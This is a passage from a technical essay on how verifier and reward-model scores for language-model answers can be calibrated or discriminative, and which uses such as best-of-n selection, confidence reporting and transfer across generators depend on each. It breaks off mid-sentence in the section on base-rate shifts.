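# Calibration of verifier scores and which downstream uses depend on it

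## What it means for a verifier score to be calibrated

A verifier is a model that judges whether a proposed answer to a question is correct, normally without access to the true answer. The answers come from a language model called the generator. The verifier outputs a number, the verifier score, which people tend to read as the probability that the answer is right. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each school mathematics test problem from a generator, scored them all with a verifier and returned the one with the highest score. Developers have since used verifier scores to weight votes, withhold answers that score too low, decide how many more answers to sample, and reward models during training.

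Some of these uses need scores that are accurate probabilities, while others only need scores that put answers in the right order. Scores can be used as probabilities if they are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of their numerical values. A verifier can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

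In a problem from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems released by Cobbe and colleagues, Tim replaces a 60-dollar cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs 10 dollars a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for taking the two together. The bundle costs 16 dollars and Netflix 10, so the correct answer for how much he saves is 34. A generator that attempts this problem four times might return 34, 34, 42 and 30. The 30 comes from forgetting the discount, and the 42 from missing the word "each" and pricing the bundle at 8 dollars. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a solution with the same mistake as the 42, which one verifier scored 0.999 and another 0.0015.

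### Where the number comes from

The 0.999 came from a classifier. To build one, developers fine-tune a language model on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, then apply a sigmoid function to a single raw output to get a score between 0 and 1. Training minimises cross-entropy, which is −log(score) for a correct solution and −log(1 − score) for an incorrect one. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. This gives some reason to hope that the scores will be calibrated, and Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) make that case for their own classifier, "under standard assumptions", in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. An unrepresentative mix of training data is one thing that can prevent this. Zhang and colleagues always trained their classifiers on equal numbers of correct and incorrect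 solutions. A classifier trained this way estimates the probability that a solution is correct when half of all solutions are, so its scores will be too high for a generator that is right one time in ten.

The 0.0015 came from a generative verifier, which writes out a check of the solution and then answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "Yes". Zhang and colleagues average this score over 32 separately sampled checks because any one check can contain a mistake.

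Developers without access to token probabilities can ask for a verdict many times and use the share of acceptances as the score. *SETS* (2025) defines its verification score this way. In one case from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), a problem from the AIME, an American high-school math competition, only one of 200 sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 601. Repeated verification correctly ranked it first, with a score of 0.98, above a wrong answer that eleven solutions shared, which scored 0.76. A single case can't show whether 0.76 was a reasonable probability, but there is a general reason for doubt, because a share of acceptances measures how consistently a model accepts. A model that overlooks the word "each" every time will accept Tim's 42 every time and score it 1.

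*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent variant in which a model grades a solution on a 20-level scale. The score is the mean grade under the model's probabilities over the levels, averaged over repeated runs and several criteria, then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 therefore means an average grade of about 14 out of 20, and nothing in the procedure ensures that solutions with that score are correct 70% of the time.

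Finally, process reward models (PRMs) score a solution step by step, including unfinished solutions. Kim and colleagues use the probability that an open PRM assigns to its "positive" class as the score. Identifying the event that this probability refers to takes some care, as discussed below.

### Measuring the two properties

Write S for the score and let Y be 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it isn't. A verifier is calibrated on a set of answers if, for every score s that occurs,

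P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

Calibration is defined over groups of answers. Tim's 42 is wrong, and no score between 0 and 1 is the right one for it on its own.

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUC (also AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the correct one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

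AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

The AUC is 1 when the scores separate the two classes perfectly and 0.5 when they do no better than chance. It depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are sorted into bins of similar score, and the ECE is the average absolute gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. A calibrated verifier has an ECE of 0, up to sampling noise.

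The Brier score is the mean of (S − Y)², so lower is better, and it reflects both properties at once. How it does so is worth seeing in full. Suppose the verifier uses only a few distinct scores. A share wₖ of the answers gets the score pₖ, and a fraction qₖ of those answers is correct. Let b be the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct. Within group k the mean squared error is qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ², which rearranges to (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). Averaging over the groups, and using the fact that the mean of qₖ(1 − qₖ) equals b(1 − b) minus the variance of the qₖ, gives

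Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through this algebra. The result is Murphy's, from 1973, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts. The first sum is the calibration term, which is zero for a calibrated verifier. The second is resolution, which measures how far the true success rates of the score groups spread around the base rate. It has a minus sign because more spread lowers the Brier score, and lower is better. The last term, b(1 − b), is the uncertainty. It depends only on the data and equals the Brier score of a verifier that scores every answer at the base rate.

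The terms for these components vary. Murphy's calibration term is often called "reliability". *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, splits the score into calibration loss and refinement loss, where refinement loss corresponds to uncertainty minus resolution. *Calibration in Context* (2026) uses miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. "Discrimination" makes the role of resolution clear, but resolution is not the same quantity as AUC. A verifier that scored every correct answer 0 and every wrong one 1 would have an AUC of 0 and the highest possible resolution, because its scores separate the answers perfectly, though in reverse order.

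### Two verifiers, one hundred answers

Take 100 answers, 50 of them correct. Verifier A scores everything 0.5. Verifier B scores each correct answer 0.99 and each wrong answer 0.98.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B | B after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of correct answers | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Score of wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.485 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0 |
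| Calibration term | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A is perfectly calibrated, since half of the answers it scores 0.5 are correct, but its scores can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn about this case, in which a model that returns the average accuracy for every input puts everything in one bin and gets an ECE of zero.

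B's scores are very poor as probabilities. With bins of width 0.1, both of its score values fall in the top bin, where the mean score is 0.985 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.485. The ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and bins narrow enough to separate 0.98 from 0.99 would give 0.495. B never scores a wrong answer above a correct one, but its Brier score is nearly twice A's. Anyone who chose between the two on Brier score alone would therefore pick A, even though A's scores contain no information about which answers are correct.

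B is easy to fix. The function 100s − 98 maps 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0, which makes every measure in the table perfect. Fitting such a function is called recalibration, and it requires some labelled answers. Recalibration can't fix A, because any function maps 0.5 to a single value c. The Brier score becomes 0.25 + (c − 0.5)², which is never below 0.25, and the AUC stays at 0.5. In general, recalibration can remove the calibration term entirely by replacing each score with the success rate of the answers that received it, but it can't raise resolution, because answers that had equal scores still have equal scores afterward. Improving A requires changing how the verifier evaluates answers.

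Published work often blurs calibration and discrimination. Kwok and colleagues describe finer grading scales as producing "better-calibrated" scores, but the gains they report are in discrimination. The gap between correct and incorrect attempts, in units of its own standard deviation, grew from 0.775 to 0.799, and the share of pairs the verifier ordered correctly rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. Kim and colleagues use Brier scores to compare verifiers' calibration, and on AIME problems their verifier's score is roughly half that of a simpler probe. Better calibration, better discrimination or both could produce that drop, and the Brier score alone can't distinguish them, though they also report other calibration measures. Reporting a separate number for each property is clearer. *LatentWeave* (2026), which describes a method for reasoning over images and text, audits its verifiers on 400 items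 each and reports an AUC of 0.89 and an ECE of 0.06 for its correctness verifier, compared with 0.70 and 0.13 for its completeness verifier.

### Ranking across problems and within one

The AUC so far has pooled the answers to all problems. Someone choosing among four answers to Tim's question needs a verifier that ranks those four well, which a high pooled AUC does not guarantee.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a verifier scores ten responses to each of two questions. On the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1. On the second, one response is correct and all ten score 0. The AUC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 on each question separately, because every comparison within a question is a tie. If we extend the example by changing the scores from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1, the verifier becomes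 perfectly calibrated, both on each question and overall, but it still can't tell correct responses from incorrect ones within either question.

The arithmetic behind such cases is simple. The AUC is an average over pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and each pair comes either from the same problem or from two different ones. If λ is the fraction from the same problem, then, as Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it,

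pooled AUC = λ × within-problem AUC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUC.

In the example above, 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same question. In real evaluations the fraction is usually far smaller, because the number of cross-problem pairs grows quickly with the number of problems. A test set with one answer per problem has λ = 0, so its AUC does not measure ranking within a problem. A score that depends only on the question has a within-problem AUC of exactly 0.5, however high its pooled AUC is.

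The gap between pooled and within-problem AUC is large in practice. Zhou and colleagues tested scores built from a generator's own token probabilities, using five models on three mathematics and science benchmarks. Their "logit gap" score, which measures how far the model's highest-scoring next token is above the alternatives, had an average pooled AUC of 0.799. On pairs of answers to the same question, its AUC was 0.583. About 99% of the pairs in the pool came from different questions, so this weakness barely affected the pooled figure. Bulut found that an estimate of problem difficulty that ignores the solution reaches an AUC of 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. He also rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal states after its first four tokens. Its AUC was 0.849 when pooled but at chance level, 0.496, within problems.

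None of these scores came from a trained verifier that reads the finished solution, and such a verifier ought to be better at comparing solutions to the same problem. But model judges show the same pattern. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade responses to 5,000 chatbot prompts and compared the grades with reference ratings of quality. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses and 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for about 74% of the variance in the judge's grades.

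The within-problem AUC is the average of the AUCs for each problem that has at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This excludes problems that the generator always or never solves, since they have no pair of correct and incorrect answers to compare.

### Calibrated overall, wrong on each kind of problem

A verifier can be calibrated over a whole set of problems but miscalibrated on the easy and hard problems within it. Suppose it gives a score of 0.7 to 200 answers, half of them for easy problems and half for hard ones. If 90 of the 100 answers to easy problems and 50 of the 100 answers to hard problems are correct, the overall accuracy is 70%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0, because the score is 0.2 too low on the easy problems and 0.2 too high on the hard ones, and these errors cancel in the average.

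The average also depends on the mix of problems. If the verifier is deployed where three problems in four are hard, 60% of the answers it scores 0.7 will be correct. A verifier that passed its test is then overconfident, even though its behaviour on any given problem hasn't changed. Calibration over a whole dataset therefore depends on both the verifier and the mix of problems and generators, since generators also differ in their base rates.

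A stricter requirement is calibration within each kind of problem g:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness developed this idea under the name multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), because they worried about risk scores that are right on average but wrong for particular groups of people. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes the requirement as calibration across a large collection of possibly overlapping subpopulations at once, whereas ordinary calibration guarantees only the average. For verifiers, the groups could be topics, difficulty levels, answer lengths or generators. A simple way to check is the maxECE that *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports, which is the highest ECE within any group. In the example, the ECE is 0 and the maxECE is 0.2.

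The groups can be as narrow as the answers to a single problem, so that 70% of the answers to that problem with a score of 0.7 must be correct. This standard is demanding, and checking it takes many labelled answers per problem. But a verifier can meet it by giving every answer its problem's base rate, which doesn't rank the answers within the problem, as in the example of the two questions with ten responses each. Calibration starts to require distinguishing between answers to the same problem only when the groups divide those answers, say into those that account for the word "each" and those that don't. If each group contains a single answer, a calibrated verifier must score every correct answer 1 and every incorrect answer 0.

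### Finished answers and unfinished solutions

The discussion so far assumes that the score is for a finished answer. The score's target is then settled, although the details of labelling matter. Cobbe and colleagues labelled a solution correct if it ended in the right number, and they point out that some solutions reach that number through flawed reasoning. A score calibrated against such labels is only the probability that the final answer matches.

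A PRM's score for a partial solution refers to the probability that a given language model, continuing from there, eventually reaches a correct answer. Park and colleagues define the success probability of a partial solution this way. If a solution to Tim's problem stops after "He gets Netflix for 10 dollars," it contains no mistake yet, and whether it ends at 34 or at 42 depends on which model writes the rest. A weak generator might finish correctly 60% of the time and a strong one 99% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) writes the target as the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far, with no symbol for the model that continues, although the probability still depends on that model.

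The training labels depend on that model even if the notation omits it. *FunPRM* (2026) describes the common way to produce them, which is to have a base model sample K complete solutions from each partial solution and use the fraction that reach the right answer as the label. A PRM trained this way estimates that base model's chances. If a different model completes the solution, a score of 0.6 may be far too low or far too high, and no single score can be calibrated for both models if their chances differ. Park and colleagues suggest this as one reason why PRMs are often miscalibrated, usually by being too optimistic, since the PRM's input doesn't specify which model will continue or by what method. Some designs deliberately fix the model that completes the solution. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) defines its step rewards through completions by a fixed reference model,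 and contrasts this with traditional reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on the optimal policy completing the solution, so developers have to learn the reward and the policy together.

One model can also predict both targets. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues makes a prediction after every token of the solution. Its last prediction is about whether a finished answer is correct, and the earlier ones are about whether an unfinished solution will turn out correct when completed by the generator that supplied the training data. *FunPRM* averages the step scores to get one score for the whole solution, but this average isn't the probability of any particular event, even if each step score is perfectly calibrated for its own moment. For example, if the steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 because the last one contains a blunder, the average is 0.63.

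### Reward models without a zero

Many reward models learn from comparisons, without right-or-wrong labels. Annotators, or an automatic check, mark one of two responses to a prompt as better, and the model learns a score r such that

P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the sigmoid function. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and only the gap between the two rewards enters it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, spell out what follows. Add any constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt if you like. Every difference within a prompt stays the same, and so do the training loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of the responses.

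Suppose such a model gives Tim's 34 a score of 2.0 and the 42 a score of 0.5. The gap of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% chance that the 34 wins the comparison. A model that scored them −1.0 and −2.5 would have the same gap and fit the training data equally well. But someone who passed the 34's score through a sigmoid to estimate the probability that it is correct would get 0.88 from the first model and 0.27 from the second.

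This is a worse position than verifier B's, because a single function corrected B's scores on all problems, whereas here each prompt could need a different correction. The win probability can be calibrated, but only as a prediction of which response wins a comparison. One response still wins when both are wrong, and a problem on which every sampled answer is wrong provides no pair of a correct and an incorrect answer to learn from.

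A pairwise loss doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, but in practice that constant can carry information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six released reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, and subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged. They then kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts and looked at how helpful human annotators had rated them. On a scale from 0 to 4, mean helpfulness was 0.07 to 0.33 points lower than with the raw scores for all six models, and the largest drop was for a model trained on pairwise preferences. A low training loss doesn't show how much of this information a given model's scores carry, so its owner has to measure it.

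Training on absolute labels determines the level of a verifier's scores. A regression loss penalises the squared difference between the score and a rating, so it rises when the scores for a prompt drift away from that prompt's ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without the part of the loss that ties a prompt's mean score to its mean rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, when choosing responses across prompts, the models trained with this part selected ones that annotators had rated 0.118 points higher, although they ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly within prompts (75.3% against 76.1%). Cross-entropy on correct and incorrect labels also determines the level of a mathematics verifier's scores, because adding a constant to all its raw scores for one problem changes the loss.

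## Picking the highest-scoring answer

We can find out what a use of verifier scores depends on by changing the scores and checking whether the decisions change. If squaring every score leaves the decisions the same, they can't depend on calibration, because squaring turns 0.8 into 0.64 without making the answer any less likely to be correct. The table lists four classes of permitted change. "Increasing" means strictly increasing, so unequal scores keep their order and stay unequal.

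| Changes that leave the decision the same | Example | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing function, even a different one for each problem | Square the scores on one problem, halve them on another | The order of the answers to each problem |
| One increasing function shared by all problems | Square every score | The order of all answers, including answers to different problems |
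| A shift and a positive rescaling, chosen separately for each problem | Add 3 to the scores on one problem, double them on another | The relative sizes of the gaps between scores on the same problem |
| None | | The numerical values of the scores |

A use that permits transforming the scores with a different increasing function for each problem also permits transforming them all with one shared increasing function, or shifting and rescaling each problem's scores separately, since both are special cases. If a use has its own setting, such as a cutoff, the test result can depend on whether the developer may adjust that setting along with the scores.

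Recalibration usually applies one increasing function to every score, as 100s − 98 did for verifier B. This keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't affect any use that depends only on that order, such as picking the highest-scoring answer.

### Best-of-n needs only the order

Best-of-n tolerates the widest range of changes to the scores because it depends only on which answer scores highest. Suppose a verifier gives Tim's two 34s scores of 0.62 and 0.55, the 42 a score of 0.58 and the 30 a score of 0.20. Best-of-4 returns the 34 that scored 0.62, and would return the same one if every score were divided by 100.

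Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of the n answers to a problem, and let sₖ be the highest. If f is a strictly increasing function, then f(sₖ) ≥ f(sⱼ) for every j, with equality only where sⱼ = sₖ. The same answer still has the highest score, and any ties are unchanged. The function can differ between problems because best-of-n never compares answers to different problems. For the same reason, the arbitrary constant that a Bradley–Terry reward model may add to all of a prompt's scores does not affect which answer is picked.

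A verifier's ECE can therefore take almost any value without changing which answer it scores highest. Verifier B has an ECE of 0.485 but picks a correct answer whenever there is one. Pooled AUC isn't a reliable measure of how well a verifier picks answers either, because it mostly compares answers to different problems.

Even the within-problem AUC measures more than best-of-n uses, because it depends on the whole ranking and best-of-n uses only the highest-scoring answer. Take 100 answers to one problem, half of them correct. If one wrong answer has the highest score and the other 49 wrong answers have the lowest scores, the AUC is 0.98, but best-of-100 returns a wrong answer. If the correct and wrong answers swap places in this ranking, the AUC is 0.02, but best-of-100 returns a correct answer.

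### What limits accuracy at large n

The ROC curve describes the top of the ranking precisely. Fix a problem and lower a threshold from the highest score to the lowest. At each threshold the verifier accepts a share T of the correct answers, the true positive rate, and a share F of the wrong ones, the false positive rate, which is one minus the true negative rate. The ROC curve plots T against F. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that best-of-n accuracy on a problem depends only on this curve and on the problem's base rate b:

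accuracy = 1 − n(1 − b) ∫₀¹ L(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF, where L(F) = (1 − b)(1 − F) + b(1 − T(F)).

The formula computes the probability that a wrong answer scores highest. If scores are continuous and the threshold is set at the score of a randomly drawn wrong answer, the false positive rate F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. L(F) is the probability that another answer scores lower, so L(F)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the others do. Any of the n answers could score highest, and each is wrong with probability 1 − b. With a perfect verifier, T = 1 everywhere, and the chance of picking a correct answer is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, the probability that at least one answer is correct.

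For n = 2 the formula reduces to a gain of b(1 − b)(2 × AUC − 1) over a single answer, so the within-problem AUC is all that matters besides the base rate. As n grows, the winning score moves toward the top of the range and the lower part of the curve's scores stops mattering. Half the time, the winner among 64 answers comes from the top 1.1% of the generator's score distribution. If the ROC curve starts at the origin with slope k, Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy approaches

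kb / (kb + 1 − b).

The slope k is how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to land among the very highest scores. If one answer in five is correct, the odds that a random answer is correct are 1 to 4. A slope of 16 raises those odds to 4 to 1 for the highest-scoring answer, so accuracy levels off at 80% as the generator produces more answers. Accuracy approaches 100% only if some share of the correct answers outscores every wrong answer.

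A verifier's performance at small n is a poor predictor of this limit. For any verifier whose limit is below 100%, Dorner and colleagues prove that other verifiers exist with almost the same accuracy up to any chosen n, one with a limit of 0% and another with a limit of 100%. In their experiments, several verifiers gave nearly identical accuracy on one GSM8K problem up to n = 3 and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well with few samples, but their performance diverged with more.

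False positives and false negatives therefore affect best-of-n selection very differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, includes a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on the MATH-500 benchmark. A reward model in the same survey, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones on a test set with synthetic errors. Suppose both give only yes-or-no verdicts, these rates hold on a problem where one answer in ten is correct, and best-of-n picks randomly among accepted answers. At large n, the selected answer is correct 22% of the time with the first verifier and 77% of the time with AceMath. Rejecting a correct answer does little harm when the generator will produce another, but an accepted wrong answer is as likely to be picked as an accepted correct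 one.

More samples can also make accuracy worse. Dorner and colleagues show that this can happen only where the ROC curve isn't concave, meaning that somewhere a higher score goes with a lower chance of being correct. A verifier calibrated on each problem's answers separately avoids this, because a higher score then always means a higher chance of being correct. Any increasing function of its scores gives the same ROC curve, so uncalibrated scores that rank the answers in the same order avoid it too.

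### Ties and combined scores

The proof requires a strictly increasing function, and rounding is not strictly increasing. Rounding verifier B's scores of 0.99 and 0.98 to one decimal place turns both into 1.0, so best-of-n has to choose between the two answers at random.

Saturation also produces ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. A sigmoid computed in that format turns every raw output above roughly 6.2 into exactly 1. Ranking answers by their raw outputs avoids these ties. Verdicts and grades produce ties when there are only a few possible values, which is why Dorner and colleagues averaged five grades per answer, each on a scale from 0 to 10. If many answers still share the top score, accuracy at large n is the proportion of those answers that are correct.

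A PRM scores each step, but best-of-n needs a single score for the whole solution, so the step scores have to be combined. Applying an increasing function to the combined score doesn't change which solution ranks highest, but applying it to the step scores first may change that. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and another has 0.65 and 0.65.

| | Steps (0.9, 0.5) | Steps (0.65, 0.65) | Winner |
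|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.45 | 0.4225 | First |
| Product after mapping s to 2s − 1 | 0 | 0.09 | Second |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.65 | Second |
| Minimum after mapping s to 2s − 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Second |

Applying the same increasing function to every step score doesn't change how answers rank by their minimum, because each answer's lowest-scoring step is still its lowest. It can change how they rank by the product of their step scores, though raising every score to the same positive power does not. Rankings by average stay the same if every score is shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive number, but other increasing functions can change them. Similarly, when a generative verifier averages over repeated checks, recalibrating each check before averaging can change which answer scores highest.

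Using only the last step's score is also safe. *CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) does this because earlier work found that the last step's score outperformed the product and the minimum for PRMs whose training labels come from sampled completions. The method's name, Calibrated Best-of-N, can mislead because the method adjusts the generator, not the verifier. It samples some answers, uses the highest-scoring ones to fit a temperature and a shift for the generator's outputs, and samples the rest from the adjusted generator.

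### Does better calibration improve selection?

Park and colleagues write that neither best-of-n nor beam search requires calibration, and the proof supports this conclusion. Beam search builds several solutions a step at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring partial ones. Kim and colleagues, however, argue that a well-calibrated verifier improves answer selection, and they offer their Multi-Sequence Verifier as evidence.

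Most verifiers score each answer separately, but the Multi-Sequence Verifier scores all the sampled answers to a problem together. It passes the generator's internal representations of the tokens in every final answer through a single transformer layer. Part of the layer's attention covers all the answers, part stays within one answer, and part connects answers that are mathematically equivalent. The verifier also receives the share of samples that agree with each answer. It produces a raw output for each sample, averages these outputs across equivalent answers and applies a sigmoid, so equivalent answers always get the same score.

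Kim and colleagues trained their verifier with cross-entropy on 64 solutions to each of 224 problems, all from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They compared it with a small probe on the generator's internal representations, an open 7-billion-parameter PRM, and a version of the verifier that scores one answer at a time. On AIME problems, the Brier score was 0.086 for the probe and 0.082 for the single-answer version. The full verifier's score was 0.069 with 4 answers per problem, 0.057 with 16 and 0.039 with 64.

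The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Among the competing methods, the PRM did best on AMC12 and Omni-MATH, the probe did best on AIME, and the probe with weighted voting did best on MATH. The PRM and the probe with weighted voting tied for best on OlympiadBench.

| | One answer | Best-of-64, single-answer version | Best competing method, 64 answers | Best-of-64, Multi-Sequence Verifier |
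|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.6 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.1 | 46.3 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| AMC12 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| AIME | 27.5 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 24.3 | 31.8 | 33.9 | 35.4 |

The gains are consistent but modest. AMC12 has only 134 problems, so the largest gain, from 55.2% to 58.7%, amounts to fewer than five problems.

These results don't show that calibration caused the gains. The Brier score also rewards discrimination, which improved too. On Omni-MATH, the pooled AUC rose from 0.884 for the probe to 0.929 for the Multi-Sequence Verifier with 64 answers. The new verifier also has information about the other sampled answers that the other verifiers lack. Kim and colleagues include a single-answer version with the same architecture to measure what that information contributes.

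In the Multi-Sequence Verifier experiments, too, lower expected calibration error (ECE) didn't always mean better selection. On MATH, the Multi-Sequence Verifier with 16 answers had a higher ECE than the probe (0.113 against 0.073) but higher selection accuracy (74.7% against 73.5%). In a test on AIME with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, the single-answer version had the lowest ECE of three verifiers, 0.044, and the lowest best-of-64 accuracy, 45.5%. The full verifier had an ECE of 0.064 and an accuracy of 53.6%. The differences in ECE are small relative to the variation between training runs, but the eight-point difference in accuracy is not. Pooled AUC didn't predict selection accuracy either. The probe's pooled AUC was slightly lower than the single-answer version's (0.953 against 0.956), but the probe solved more of the problems, 52.2%.

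Still, calibration and selection can easily improve together. If a verifier output the true probability of correctness given all its inputs, its scores would be calibrated, and picking the highest-scoring answer would be the best choice those inputs allow. Training with cross-entropy moves a verifier toward this ideal, and additional inputs improve the ideal verifier itself. Both improvements would then have a common cause, without one causing the other.

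An experiment could test whether calibration explains the gain in accuracy. It would fit an increasing function to the trained probe's final scores on held-out problems until their ECE matches that of the Multi-Sequence Verifier, then run best-of-64 again with the adjusted scores. If calibration explained the gain, the accuracy gap would close. The proof implies instead that the probe would select the same answers, except where the function creates ties. A second experiment could retrain the probe with the share of agreeing samples as an added input, to measure how much of the gap this information closes.

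Access to all the candidates isn't enough by itself, however. Kim and colleagues also tested GenSelect, which prompts a language model to read all the candidates and name the best one without scoring them. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge and 16 answers per problem, GenSelect chose a correct answer for 45.5% of AMC12 problems, compared with 54.0% for the Multi-Sequence Verifier.

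*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) applies such a control to video question answering, where a verifier that rewatches the video might solve the problem itself. The study runs each verifier with and without the candidate answers. On the TempCompass benchmark, one verifier beat a majority vote among the candidates by 7.9 points when it saw them, but scored another 1.1 points higher when it didn't. Its advantage over the vote therefore wasn't evidence that it was good at selecting answers.

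### Confidence in the selected answer

Many applications show the user a confidence along with the answer. If that confidence is the winning score, its numerical value matters, so the score can't be changed even when the answer would stay the same. For example, squaring the scores would return the same answer with a different confidence.

Calibration over a whole dataset isn't enough for picking the highest-scoring answer, because selection changes the mix of problems among answers with the same score. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard, and a verifier gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1.

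| | Share of answers scored 0.9 | Of those, correct | Share of answers scored 0.1 | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 90% | 95% | 10% | 55% |
| Hard problems | 10% | 45% | 90% | 5% |

The verifier is perfectly calibrated over all answers. Nine in ten of the answers it scores 0.9 are for easy problems, so 90% of the answers with that score are correct. By a similar calculation, 10% of the answers it scores 0.1 are correct.

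With 64 answers per problem, almost every hard problem has at least one answer that scores 0.9, and best-of-64 selects it. Hard problems therefore supply half of the selected answers, though they supply only a tenth of all answers that score 0.9. The selected answers still score 0.9, but only 70% are correct, the average of 95% on easy problems and 45% on hard ones. Selection raises accuracy from 50% for a single answer, but it raises the verifier's confidence much more. The size of the error depends on the number of answers per problem. With four, 82% of the selected answers that score 0.9 are correct.

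If a verifier scores each answer separately and is calibrated on each individual problem, the highest score is still calibrated. The samples are independent once the problem is fixed, so the other answers' lower scores give no further information about whether the top answer is correct. Picking the highest-scoring answer can cause overconfidence when the same score corresponds to different probabilities of being correct on different problems.

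Kim and colleagues measured this effect and found that it was large for the probe. The table gives the ECE over all answers and over the answers selected by best-of-64.

| | Probe, all answers | Probe, selected answers | Multi-Sequence Verifier, selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.073 | 0.185 | 0.132 |
| AIME | 0.102 | 0.301 | 0.075 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.121 | 0.419 | 0.130 |

The ECE counts scores that are too high and scores that are too low in the same way, but on Omni-MATH some of the probe's scores must have been too high. Only 33% of its selected answers were correct, so scores that were too low could contribute at most 0.33 to the ECE of 0.419.

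The Multi-Sequence Verifier does much better on AIME and Omni-MATH, probably because its scores can reflect disagreement among the samples, which is a sign that a problem is hard. With 16 answers per problem on MATH, selection barely changed its ECE, from 0.113 over all answers to 0.116 over the selected ones. But an error of 0.13 after best-of-64 on two of the three benchmarks is still substantial.

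Anyone who reports the winning score as a confidence should therefore check its calibration on selected answers, using the same n as in deployment. A correction that works for best-of-4 may leave the scores overconfident for best-of-64.

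## How calibration changes with problem difficulty and with the generator

Best-of-n can harm a verifier's calibration by changing the mix of problems behind a given score. Using the verifier on harder problems or with another generator can harm it more directly. The base rate of correct answers may change while the verifier scores correct and wrong answers as before. The scoring itself may also change, because the new problems are too hard for the verifier to judge or because the new generator's mistakes look more convincing. A simple formula corrects for a change in the base rate but not for a change in scoring, and in practice the two often occur together.

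### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.8 to 8% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, 40 correct and 10 wrong answers get that score. The score is calibrated in this case, because 80% of the answers that get it are correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers are correct and the same percentages apply, 8 correct and 18 wrong answers get a score of 0.8, so only 31% of the answers with that score are correct.

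Bayes' rule gives the general result. In terms of odds, with b for the base rate,

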